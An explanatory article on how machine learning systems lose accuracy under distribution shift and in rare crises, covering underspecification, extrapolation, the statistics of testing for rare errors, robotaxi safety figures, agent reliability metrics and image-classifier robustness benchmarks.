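# How AI systems perform in rare crises outside their training data

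## Training data and crisis conditions

Most artificial intelligence systems in use today are machine learning models, programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Weather services use them to forecast storms, banks to score loan applicants, and hospitals to predict which patients will get worse. The examples come overwhelmingly from ordinary days. Pandemics, wars, market panics and grid emergencies contribute few or none, so many researchers worry that the models will fail in these crises, when mistakes do the most harm.

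The worry is about AI systems that do the job their builders gave them but get the answer wrong, not about deliberate misuse or systems that pursue their own goals. It combines several claims, and some could be true even if others are false. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI weather systems with a leading physics-based one and found that the AI systems did better on record heat at almost every forecast range tested, which is close to the opposite of what the worry predicts.

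### What the examples settle and what they leave open

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, and large models have billions of them. To train one, developers feed in an input x (say, today's temperature, the weekday and the season), compare the formula's output with the known correct answer y (the electricity people actually used), and measure the error with a penalty called the loss. An algorithm, usually gradient descent, adjusts every parameter in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this over all n examples many times. The goal is to find the formula f with the smallest average loss, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). Developers then test f on examples they held back, usually a random sample of the same collection.

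The training distribution is the range and mix of conditions in the training data, and the model is trained and tested only within it. If the data include no 48 °C afternoons, training does not penalise a wildly wrong prediction for one, and the held-back test will not detect the error.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) show in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that a good test score indicates a model's average performance on future data from the same distribution, but little about its performance beyond that. Their simplest case is a simulated epidemic with two unknown numbers, β, the rate at which infected people pass the disease on, and D, the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, while nearly everyone can still catch the disease, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the case counts reveal only that difference. If the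 rate is 0.2 a day, the data fit both a disease with β = 1.2 that leaves people infectious for one day and a disease with β = 0.25 that leaves them infectious for twenty. In the same model, the first peaks with about 1.5% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 48%.

In the team's runs, parameter pairs that fit the early data equally well predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart, and which pair training produced depended on the arbitrary starting value of D. The formula was correct, since the team had generated the data from it, but the early data did not contain enough information to predict the peak. Epidemiologists who advise governments supply the missing information from outside the case counts, using knowledge such as how the virus behaves in patients and how often people meet.

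Larger models have the same problem, which the paper calls underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 versions of a genetic risk score that did about equally well on British participants in a medical database. The versions' performance on that group was only weakly correlated with their performance on participants of other backgrounds (rank correlation 0.135).

A model can still behave predictably outside its training data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied a basic kind of neural network, whose units pass positive signals through and turn negative ones to zero. They proved, for two-layer networks under idealised conditions, that predictions approach a straight line as inputs move away from the training range. In experiments with many network sizes, this happened almost immediately outside that range, where a straight line accounted for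 more than 99% of the variation in the predictions. A network trained on a quadratic curve therefore follows the curve as far as its examples go, then departs from it. If the true relationship is a straight line, the network can continue it correctly, provided that the examples covered every direction.

The network's design and training method constrain a model's predictions far from its training examples, but the examples themselves don't. Whether those predictions match the world depends on luck, or on a designer who knew enough about the problem to choose a design that extrapolates correctly.

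Those straight lines also cause overconfidence in models that sort inputs into classes. As a class score keeps climbing, the probability the model computes from it approaches certainty. Hein and colleagues showed that networks of this type produce arbitrarily high confidence far from their data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains that this happens because the outermost regions of the input space have no outer edge, and the network applies one fixed straight-line formula throughout each of them.

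### Kinds of change

Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions a system was trained on and the conditions in which it is used. For example, a driver who learned in Arizona faces a distribution shift when starting a job in Norway in January. Formally, the joint probability distribution of inputs and outcomes, P(X, Y), differs between training and use.

In covariate shift, the inputs change while the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(Y | X), stays the same. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang et al., 2025) gives the example of an image classifier that learns to recognise chairs and bikes from photographs and then has to recognise them in paintings. A painted chair still counts as a chair, but it looks different from the photographs the classifier learned from.

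In concept shift, the relation between inputs and correct outputs changes. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of soft drink names, which vary across the United States. "Coke" means one brand in some places and any fizzy drink in others, so a translation program trained on English from one region would mistranslate the word in another.

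Covariate shift and concept shift need different remedies. Under covariate shift, developers can in principle reweight the training examples, giving more weight to those that are more common in the new conditions. This works while the old and new conditions overlap. When they barely overlap, a few unusual examples get enormous weights and the estimate becomes useless. Reweighting also can't make up for examples missing from the training data. There is no general defence against concept shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks it as the hardest kind of shift for any learning method, since no model can withstand arbitrary changes in the relation it learned.

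In extreme conditions, covariate shift and concept shift become harder to tell apart. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) contains a proof that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined where training and deployment conditions do not overlap. For example, if nobody has ever recorded electricity demand at 48 °C, the data cannot show whether the old link between heat and demand still holds at that temperature.

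Other terms describe how rare or extreme a case is. A tail event is so rare that the training data hold few or no examples of it, like a once-in-a-century flood in a town with forty years of river readings. A record-breaking event is more extreme than anything in the historical record for that place and season. Van Velthoven and colleagues measure how extreme a weather record is. For each patch of land and calendar month, they take the highest temperature between 1979 and 2021 as the record. A new record's depth is the amount by which it exceeds that temperature, divided by the standard deviation of that month's yearly maxima. If the July record is 40 °C and the standard deviation of July maxima is 1.5 °C, a reading of 43 °C has a depth of 2. Records need not be very rare, and hot records over land now occur several times more often than they would in a stable climate.

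By the standard definition, a model extrapolates when a new case falls outside the convex hull of the training data (the shape a rubber sheet would take if stretched tight around all the points). In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue that with more than about 100 input variables, practically every new case falls outside the hull. An image classifier would then be extrapolating almost all the time, even when it works well. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* that most test cases do lie within the hull in the network's last hidden layer, which needs few dimensions, but also concluded that the hull was probably the wrong criterion. For crises, a simpler definition is enough. Extrapolation means predicting for inputs or outcomes beyond the range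 seen in training, measured in quantities people care about, such as temperature, caseload or price.

### Three ways a crisis can be new

In the first, a familiar quantity moves outside its past range. The air in a record heatwave obeys the same physics as before, but its temperature is higher than any previously recorded. The model must extrapolate, and its accuracy depends on whether its extrapolation matches how the air actually behaves at those temperatures.

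A learned relationship can also stop holding. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) names a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as a common cause. After such a change, applications may show the same incomes, jobs and debts as last year, but different people fail to repay. Every input is still within the training range, so a check for unusual inputs doesn't detect the problem, and the lender finds out months later, when the payments stop.

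A crisis can also remove something an AI system depends on, such as electricity, a network connection, sensors or, usually, a person who can take over, without changing the model itself. Robotaxis in San Francisco faced this kind of failure when a blackout put out the traffic lights. The vocabulary of distribution shift describes such failures poorly because it covers inputs and outcomes. A dead sensor is at most an unusual input, and the absence of an operator who has the flu is neither an input nor an outcome.

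A pandemic can cause three kinds of problem for a hospital's AI system in the same week: more patients than in any past winter, symptoms that no longer point to the usual disease, and a short-staffed night shift. Identifying which one caused the harm still matters because the remedies differ. More examples of extreme cases might help with the first, while the second requires recent outcome data, collected quickly. Operational problems like the third may need a fix outside the model, such as extra staff or a backup generator.

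### Four claims inside the worry

1. Error rates rise in crises.
2. Errors cost more in crises.
3. Errors coincide, so that separately built systems go wrong at the same time.
4. The usual safeguards weaken, so that people and backup systems catch fewer errors.

Testing the first claim requires comparing the system's errors in a crisis with its errors in ordinary conditions. For anyone deciding whether to use the system, it matters more how its errors in a crisis compare with those of the person or older model that would otherwise do the job. If both have the same error rate in ordinary conditions, a model whose errors double in a storm is still a better choice than an alternative whose errors triple.

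The second claim is about stakes and could be true even of a model with a constant error rate, since a few bad days can account for most of a year's harm. The third matters because backups and diversification rely on errors happening at different times. Two systems that are each wrong one day in a hundred, independently, are both wrong one day in ten thousand. If the same unusual days cause both to fail, that figure rises towards one in a hundred. The fourth could hold even if a model were as accurate as usual in a crisis, because it could still do more damage if nobody had time to check it.

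### Where the worry comes from

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed five research problems concerning accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design. The last was robustness to distributional shift. They wanted a model in new conditions to often perform well and to detect when it was performing badly.

The second requirement is more original, and it supports the claim about safeguards. Some of the team had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings do very poorly on noisy ones while reporting high confidence. A medical classifier with the same flaw can give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that no one flags it for a doctor. A safety check that relies on a trained model can fail unnoticed for the same reason. Amodei and colleagues also recognised that there may not be time to ask a human for help.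 But their paper was a research agenda and reported no experiments. Its most alarming case was a hypothetical software agent that overloads a power grid because it confidently misjudges a region's need for power.

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, shifted the emphasis to rare events with very large consequences. Their everyday example is a stop sign, which a self-driving car may encounter tilted, half hidden, printed on a shirt, or upside down in a traffic officer's hand. Companies had by then collected petabytes of driving data, but their models still failed on many unusual road scenes. Hendrycks and colleagues also argued that developers have an incentive to make a system fairly robust, but much less incentive to prepare it for something that has never happened.

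Their main historical case is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to market aberrations, set off a feedback loop and erased a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes. The crash shows that automated systems can fail together, but it is weaker evidence for the third claim than it first appears. The programs were reacting to one another, which is different from separate models making the same mistake, and automated trading need not involve a learned model. Large groups of people also failed to handle the 2008 financial crisis and Covid-19, and Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from this that matching human robustness would not be enough. But these human failures also weaken the case against replacing people with AI systems.

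In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, written for Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) separate mistakes, where an AI system causes harm without realising it, from misuse, misalignment and structural risks. Their example of a mistake is an AI agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. They consider severe harm from mistakes significantly less likely than from misuse or misalignment, reasoning that testing and other ordinary safety engineering have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely.

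That judgement is reasonable for what it covers. Shah and colleagues define severe harm as harm to humanity at large, so a regional blackout or a wave of wrong diagnoses would fall well short of their definition. Testing is also weakest for conditions that nobody has seen and few would think to simulate, and one precaution they recommend is keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes. The third claim, about systems failing together, falls partly under what they call structural risks, where no single system is at fault. They also leave these out of scope, because such risks are much harder for any one developer to address.

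## Why average accuracy hides crisis errors

Hospitals and grid operators that compare models usually look at average-case metrics, scores such as overall accuracy that weight every test case equally whatever its stakes. Crises make up so little of a typical test set that a model can do badly in them and lose almost nothing on its score. The harm from its errors depends on more than how many there are:

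Expected harm per decision = Σ P(c) × e(c) × k(c)

The sum runs over conditions c, such as ordinary days and crises. P(c) is the share of decisions made under condition c, e(c) is the error rate there, and k(c) is the average loss per error there. Overall accuracy is 1 − Σ P(c) × e(c), which leaves out k(c).

A hypothetical system makes 10,000 decisions a year, 100 of them in crises. Its error rate is 1% on ordinary days and 20% in crises, and a crisis error does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one. It makes 99 ordinary errors and 20 crisis errors, so its overall accuracy is 98.8%. If an ordinary error does one unit of harm, the ordinary errors do 99 units in total and the crisis errors do 2,000, so about 95% of the harm comes from the 1% of decisions made in crises.

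That figure results from both brittleness (a higher error rate in crises) and stakes (greater harm per error). Changing one at a time shows how much each contributes.

| Invented case | Crisis error rate | Cost of a crisis error | Overall accuracy | Share of harm in crises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1% | 1 | 99.0% | 1% |
| Brittleness only | 20% | 1 | 98.8% | 17% |
| Stakes only | 1% | 100 | 99.0% | 50% |
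| Both | 20% | 100 | 98.8% | 95% |

Because mistakes in crises do more damage, a person with a steady 1% error rate would still cause just over half of their total harm in crises. A finding that most of a model's harm falls in crises therefore doesn't show that the model is brittle. Brittleness raises the total harm, from 199 units a year when the error rate stays at 1% to 2,099 when it rises to 20% in crises.

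Developers who use accuracy to choose between improvements can also pick the one that prevents less harm. Halving the ordinary error rate raises the system's accuracy to 99.3% and cuts harm by about 2%, while halving the crisis error rate raises accuracy only to 98.9% but cuts harm by 48%.

The formula counts the harm from each error separately, but the tenth wrong diagnosis in an overwhelmed hospital may do more damage than the first. It also requires an estimate of how often crises occur, which is usually a guess. If crises make up 2% of decisions instead of 1%, the harm in the example nearly doubles, while accuracy barely changes.

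### What testing can show about rare errors

The crisis error rate is the hardest number to obtain. If a system's true error rate is p, its chance of making no errors in n independent test cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A system that makes no errors in n cases therefore has a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on its error rate. Showing with 95% confidence that a crisis error rate is below 1% takes about 300 crisis cases without an error. If crises are 1% of cases, a random sample needs about 30,000 cases to include that many. A sample of 1,000 would include about ten crises, and the system in the example, with its 20% crisis error rate, would have about an 11% chance of handling all ten without an error.

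That calculation assumes independent cases, and cases from the same crisis aren't independent. Patients in one pandemic wave share a virus, a season and an overloaded staff, so a model that is wrong about one of them is probably wrong about many. The usual correction divides the sample size n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per crisis and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within one. If a hospital has 10,000 test patients from two waves of 5,000, and ρ is only 0.1, they provide about as much information as 20 independent patients. Even if the model made no errors, the upper bound on its error rate would be roughly 14%. If the model either works for a whole wave or fails for all of it, the sample size is two, and success in both waves is compatible with a failure chance of up to 78% in the next. Banks have the same difficulty when they check their risk models against past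 losses.

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the US policy research institute RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is the 3/n rule applied to miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

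That is the easy case because it assumes no deaths. If the fleet's death rate were similar to the human one, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths. Showing that a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human one is safer would take about 5 billion miles, and even then the test would have only a 50% chance of detecting the difference. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one could be enough to show a comparable injury rate.

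Ten years later, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has almost reached the first of those totals, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026. But those miles included at least one death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an Arizona news report, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The Waymo car seems to have done nothing wrong, but the human rate also counts deaths regardless of blame. The report covers deaths only from June 2025 to May 2026, so there may have been others. Even if this were the only one, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's death rate would be about 1.7 per 100 million miles, above the 2013 human rate. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*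 (2026) notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

Injuries are different, as Kalra and Paddock expected. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research body of US car insurers, reported in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places and years. The comparison covered about 50 million driverless miles.

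All these totals treat miles as much alike. A member of a safety engineering mailing list used the RAND figures to work out how few miles would be needed for ordinary crashes. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, the safety engineer Thomas (2016) added that the cars must drive under the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers. Meeting that condition would make the average comparable but would provide little information about emergencies. If a city has one major blackout in the test period, the fleet's blackout record covers only one event, however many miles it drives that night.

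### Alternatives to the average

The simplest alternative is to report results by condition. IIHS found that Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers, but the gap was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, on a small sample, Waymo's cars crashed 4% more often than human drivers. Splitting the data this way makes the numbers noisier, and it works only for conditions that testers thought to define and record. Testers also have to choose those conditions using only information available beforehand. If they score weather forecasts only on days when a record fell, a forecaster who predicts a record every day will look excellent.

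Worst-group accuracy is a system's accuracy on the group where it performs worst. For the invented system it is 80%, which is much more informative than the 98.8% average. A developer who trains for it can't offset errors in crisis cases with gains in ordinary ones. But the measure requires labelled groups with enough cases in each. It also ignores how common each group is and how serious its errors are, so a group of trivial decisions with 70% accuracy would take priority over the crisis group. The lowest of several noisy estimates also tends to be too low. If ten groups of 50 cases each have a true accuracy of 90%, the worst will typically score about 84% by chance.

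Expected shortfall, a measure from finance, is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. It can be calculated without group labels. For the invented system, the worst 100 of the 10,000 decisions are the 20 crisis errors and 80 of the ordinary errors, so the expected shortfall is (20 × 100 + 80 × 1) / 100 = 20.8 units. If the error rate had stayed at 1%, the expected shortfall would be about 2, and accuracy would be 0.2 percentage points higher.

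Computing expected shortfall requires assigning a loss to every error. It also assumes that the observed losses represent the tail fairly, but the worst 1% of a 1,000-case test is only ten cases. If the test set contains no crisis, expected shortfall looks reassuring, as accuracy does, because neither measure includes crisis errors. Where errors cluster, ranking the worst days or weeks makes more sense than ranking the worst single decisions, though it leaves even fewer observations to average.

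Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics for estimating events more extreme than any yet observed. Engineers use it, for instance, to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of readings, by fitting a curve to only the largest values and extending it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to chatbots, which may answer a few thousand test queries safely and still give a dangerous answer somewhere among billions in use. For each query, the team estimated p, the probability that the model's answer would contain the harmful content, and converted it to a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises. The team fitted a line to the ten highest scores in samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and extended it to as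 many as 90,000 queries.

The forecasts of the riskiest query came within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, against 72% for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of modelling the tail separately. But Jones and colleagues assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. They note that trial data from real users can correct part of any mismatch but cannot anticipate changes over time. Their method estimates how bad the worst of many more ordinary queries will be, but in a crisis the mix of queries changes. Similarly, a line fitted to forty years of river readings is a poor guide to floods once the valley upstream has been paved over.

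None of these measures adds information about crises that the data lack. Aviation engineers face a similar problem, because the US regulator's target is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and by the 3/n rule, confirming that in flight would take 3 billion hours without one. Aviation and nuclear engineers partly get round the lack of data by analysing the system itself. They list the ways it can fail, estimate the probability of each and set stricter requirements where the consequences are worse. This works when they can trace a failure through parts whose behaviour they understand, which is harder in an AI system with billions of learned parameters.

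### Reliability scores for AI agents

Researchers have begun to borrow from those fields to test AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task through a series of actions such as searching the web or changing a booking. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve metrics under four headings: consistency (whether the agent does the same thing on repeated runs), robustness (whether it copes with small changes and faults), predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how often and how badly it breaks rules).

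Agents with the same average accuracy can differ in how consistently they succeed. The team ran each task five times and scored consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks scores 1, while an agent that solves every task 60% of the time scores about 0.04. A company can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but it can't do this with the second, which could fail any task.

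Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Over that period, reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, improved noticeably. But on GAIA the models got no better at giving higher confidence to their successes than to their failures, and some of the newest were worse at it. That ability matters most in crises, because a company needs it to pass doubtful cases to a person.

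Surprisingly, most models coped well when the team injected faults such as failed logins and broken tools with a probability of 20%, but several did worse when the team reworded the instructions without changing the meaning of the task. The first result is mildly good news about crises that knock out supporting services, though a failed search request is a much smaller disruption than a regional blackout. The tests cover small departures from ordinary conditions, and the team acknowledges that its perturbations are only a subset of the changes agents meet in practice.

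Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score because, they reasoned, an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%. Their separate safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, which is close to the expected-harm formula. But severity runs only from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a serious one, so a serious violation counts as much as four minor ones, compared with 100 in the invented example. The newest models broke rules much less often, and serious violations were rare, but because the severity scale is so compressed, the safety score mostly reflects how often agents break rules. Another language model judged the violations, which adds its own errors.

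*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) argues that most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. It adds that agent rankings change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge. If the choice of ordinary tasks can reorder the rankings, they are weak evidence about which agent to trust in an emergency.

### Comparing the AI with what it would replace

An AI system is the better choice if its expected harm across all conditions is lower than that of the person or older model it would replace, so even a 20% error rate in crises may be acceptable.

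Suppose the staff who would otherwise make the invented system's decisions are wrong 8% of the time on ordinary days and 30% of the time in crises. Their error rate nearly quadruples in a crisis, while the AI's rises twentyfold. But the staff cause 3,792 units of harm a year and the AI causes 2,099, because the AI is wrong less often in both conditions.

Now suppose a more skilled team has error rates of 3% on ordinary days and 10% in crises. Its overall accuracy is 96.9%, below the AI's 98.8%, but its errors cause only 1,297 units of harm. Using the AI on ordinary days and the team in crises would reduce harm to 1,099. This assumes that someone recognises the crisis in time and that the team stays as good at crisis decisions when it no longer makes the ordinary ones. If lack of practice raises its crisis error rate from 10% to just 12%, the advantage over leaving the team in charge of everything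 disappears.

Data on how well people perform in crises is usually missing. Researchers can rerun an older model on data from a past crisis and compare it with a new one case by case, as the study of record heat did with weather models, but they can't put people through the same crisis again. Even for ordinary driving, the human baseline is partly an estimate. Drivers don't report every minor crash, so Waymo, according to Clubic, adjusts the human injury-crash figures by 32% before comparing them with its own.

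Comparisons can also go wrong when the AI stops operating in hard cases. Waymo paused its freeway service in several cities in May 2026 to fix its operations around construction sites, and a paused service has no crashes. The pause may well have been the right decision, but if an AI system withdraws whenever conditions get bad, its error rate will look excellent. The comparison therefore has to include what happens to the people who were relying on it. The opposite mistake is to hold the AI to a standard that nobody else meets. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* warns against this mistake in deciding when to allow driverless cars on the road. If human drivers make more fatal mistakes than an imperfect car, people die while regulators wait for a perfect one.

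## Measured accuracy loss when conditions change

Crises provide too few cases to measure a model's error rate, so most of the evidence on how accuracy falls comes from milder changes that researchers can sample thousands of times, such as new photographs, another hospital or a later year. Much of this evidence concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to a category such as "teapot" or "truck". The best-known experiments used models from 2012 to 2021, so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. The relationship the experiments found between accuracy before and after a change matters more for crises than any single score, but researchers still dispute it.

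### New photographs from the same sources

CIFAR-10 (tiny labelled photographs in ten categories) and ImageNet (labelled photographs in 1,000 categories) were the standard tests of image classifiers for a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt both test sets, using new images from the same sources and giving labellers the same instructions. They then scored a decade's worth of published models on 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 new ImageNet images.

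Every model lost accuracy on the new test images. The best one on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, which nearly tripled its error rate. The best on ImageNet fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss equal to about five years of progress. Chance can't explain these drops, because with 10,000 images it moves a score by about one point at most. Ten years of tuning models to the same test images doesn't seem to explain them either, because the newest and most heavily tuned models would then have lost the most, and they lost the least. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new one. On ImageNet, new accuracy was about 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2, and on CIFAR-10 about 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 (both in percentage points).

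The most likely cause of the loss is a small difference in how the images were selected. To check the ImageNet labels, Recht and colleagues showed each picture to at least ten online workers, who picked out the ones that matched a category. The team then built three correctly labelled test sets from the same pool, which differed in the average share of workers who had picked each image. When that share was 73%, close to the 71% for the original images, models lost 11.8 points of accuracy on average. At 85% they lost 3.2 points, and at 93% they gained 2.1. This range of about 14 points is as wide as the gap between the weakest and strongest neural networks in the study, excluding the 2012 network AlexNet and a few built to match its accuracy.

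On CIFAR-10, the team also tested people on the original images and the new ones that were hardest for the models, and human accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. This is one of the few direct comparisons with people in this literature, and people handled the change better than the models did.

### Upturned chairs and unfamiliar hospitals

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) tested image classifiers on photographs taken under deliberately varied conditions. ImageNet usually shows a chair upright, in a room, from the front. For ObjectNet, workers photographed objects in their own homes, with the rotation, background and camera angle chosen at random. Leading classifiers from 2012 to 2018 showed a 40–45% drop in performance on the 113 of its 313 categories that also appear in ImageNet. The objects were mostly centred and in full view, which should have made the task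 easier. Some labels may have been faulty, but another researcher allowed for that and still found a substantial drop.

Randomly rotating objects shows how much a model relies on their being upright, but few users need to classify objects in unusual positions. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), developed with specialists, contains ten tasks in which the change in conditions comes from real use. The table gives scores on six of them for models trained in the ordinary way.

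| Task | What changes | Measure | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue images | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Classifying land use from satellites | Year and region | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Identifying animals in camera-trap photos | Camera | F1 score, averaged over species | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Finding wheat heads in field photos | Place and time | Accuracy, averaged over fields | 63.3% | 49.6% |
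| Completing computer code | Code repository | Accuracy on method and class names | 75.4% | 67.9% |
| Detecting toxic comments | Average group to worst group | Accuracy | 92.2% | 56.0% |

The last row has the largest gap, but it isn't comparable to the others because nothing changed between training and use. It compares the average accuracy over all comments (92.2%) with the accuracy for the worst-served demographic group (56.0%), showing how a high average can hide low accuracy for one group.

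New conditions may also be harder for any model, however well prepared. For example, wheat grows more densely in some regions, and crowded heads are harder to pick out. To check for this in the wheat and satellite tasks, Koh and colleagues trained a second model on a mixture that included examples from the new conditions, and scored both models on the same test images. The second model did much better, so most of the gap came from unfamiliarity. After a crisis, a hospital likewise has to work out whether its model failed because the patients were unfamiliar or because they were harder for anyone to diagnose. Using this method to find out requires many labelled cases from the crisis itself.

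Koh and colleagues selected tasks with large drops in accuracy. They left out other real changes they had examined, including driving scenes from different places and product reviews from different years, because accuracy barely moved. WILDS therefore shows that a change of hospital or camera can cause a large drop in accuracy, but not how often such changes do. The team also tried three training methods designed for these problems. None of them clearly beat ordinary training except on the toxic comments, where accuracy for the worst group rose from 56% to 70%, still far below the average.

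### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple methods that copy the label of the most similar training image to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy in familiar conditions against its accuracy in new ones, and on many tasks the points fell almost exactly on a line. The fit explained 99.6% of the variation between models on Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet images and 98.4% on the satellite task. On camera-trap photos, it explained 88% for models with earlier training on ImageNet and 54% for those without.

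The lines are straightest on a probit scale, which stretches the ends of the range so that a rise from 98% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%. Recht and colleagues had already sketched why a line might appear. Suppose every image has a difficulty τ, every model has a skill s, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulty is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the model's accuracy is

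acc = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Changing μ and σ then moves every model's probit score by the same linear rule. The published ImageNet scores fit this fairly well. The probit score falls by 0.36 for the best model, 0.34 for a middling one and 0.31 for AlexNet, as if each new picture were about a third of a unit harder for all of them. Recht and colleagues offered this only as an illustration. It depends on all models sharing a single scale of difficulty, so it gives no reason to expect a linear relationship when models rely on different clues.

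Training for longer, or on more images of the same kind, raised accuracy in both familiar and changed conditions but did not alter the relationship between the two. A developer who adds another million ordinary examples can therefore expect better results in mildly changed conditions, but accuracy will still drop by the usual amount for a model of that quality.

To separate the two kinds of gain, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined effective robustness:

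ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy in familiar conditions, acc₂ is its accuracy in new ones, and β gives the acc₂ that the line predicts for a standard model with the same acc₁.

Recht and colleagues' ImageNet plot makes a good example. The horizontal axis is accuracy on the old images, the vertical axis is accuracy on the new ones, and a model that lost nothing would lie on the diagonal. ResNet-152, a widely used network, is at 78.3% and 67.0%. The line predicts 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7%, so its effective robustness is 0.3 points, or practically nothing. It lost 11.3 points, as almost any model of that quality would. An imaginary model with the same 78.3% on the old images but 73% on the new ones would have an effective robustness of 6.3 points and would still lose 5.3. (Taori and colleagues fit their lines on stretched axes, which changes the predictions slightly.)

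Effective robustness is useful to researchers but can mislead a buyer such as a hospital or a bank, for whom accuracy in the new conditions is what matters. Some of the models that Taori and colleagues tested had been trained to resist deliberately altered images. On a test that used the worst of several near-identical video frames, their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, yet they were 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the ordinary models they were derived from. Their accuracy fell less because it was lower to begin with.

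The study tested 204 models, including 86 built for robustness, and most of those 86 did about as well on natural changes as their accuracy on the standard test predicted. Success against artificial changes, such as added blur or simulated snow, hardly predicted success on new photographs (a correlation of 0.24), so distorting ordinary data may be a poor way to prepare a model for a crisis. Only training on larger and more varied datasets helped across several natural changes, and the gains were small. In the best case, it cut the accuracy loss on the new ImageNet images from 8.6 percentage points to 7.5, and one model trained on 300 million images did no better than its standard accuracy predicted.

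### Training on very broad data

OpenAI's CLIP model learns to match images with the text that accompanies them. It can sort pictures into categories from the category names alone, without training on labelled examples of the task, which is called zero-shot use. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, compared accuracy on ImageNet with accuracy on seven natural variations, including sketches and video frames. A standard network made five times as many mistakes on the variations as on ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP shrank the gap between the two accuracies by up to 75%.

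Most of that advantage disappeared when the team fitted a simple classifier on top of CLIP using ImageNet's labelled images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the variations fell slightly, with losses of 4.7 points on artistic renditions and 3.8 on ObjectNet. A company that tunes a broad model on its own ordinary cases may therefore improve every score it normally checks and gain nothing in unfamiliar conditions. Other ways of tuning may do less damage. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that after further training on ImageNet, CLIP-type models were less robust than before but still clearly more robust than ordinary models.

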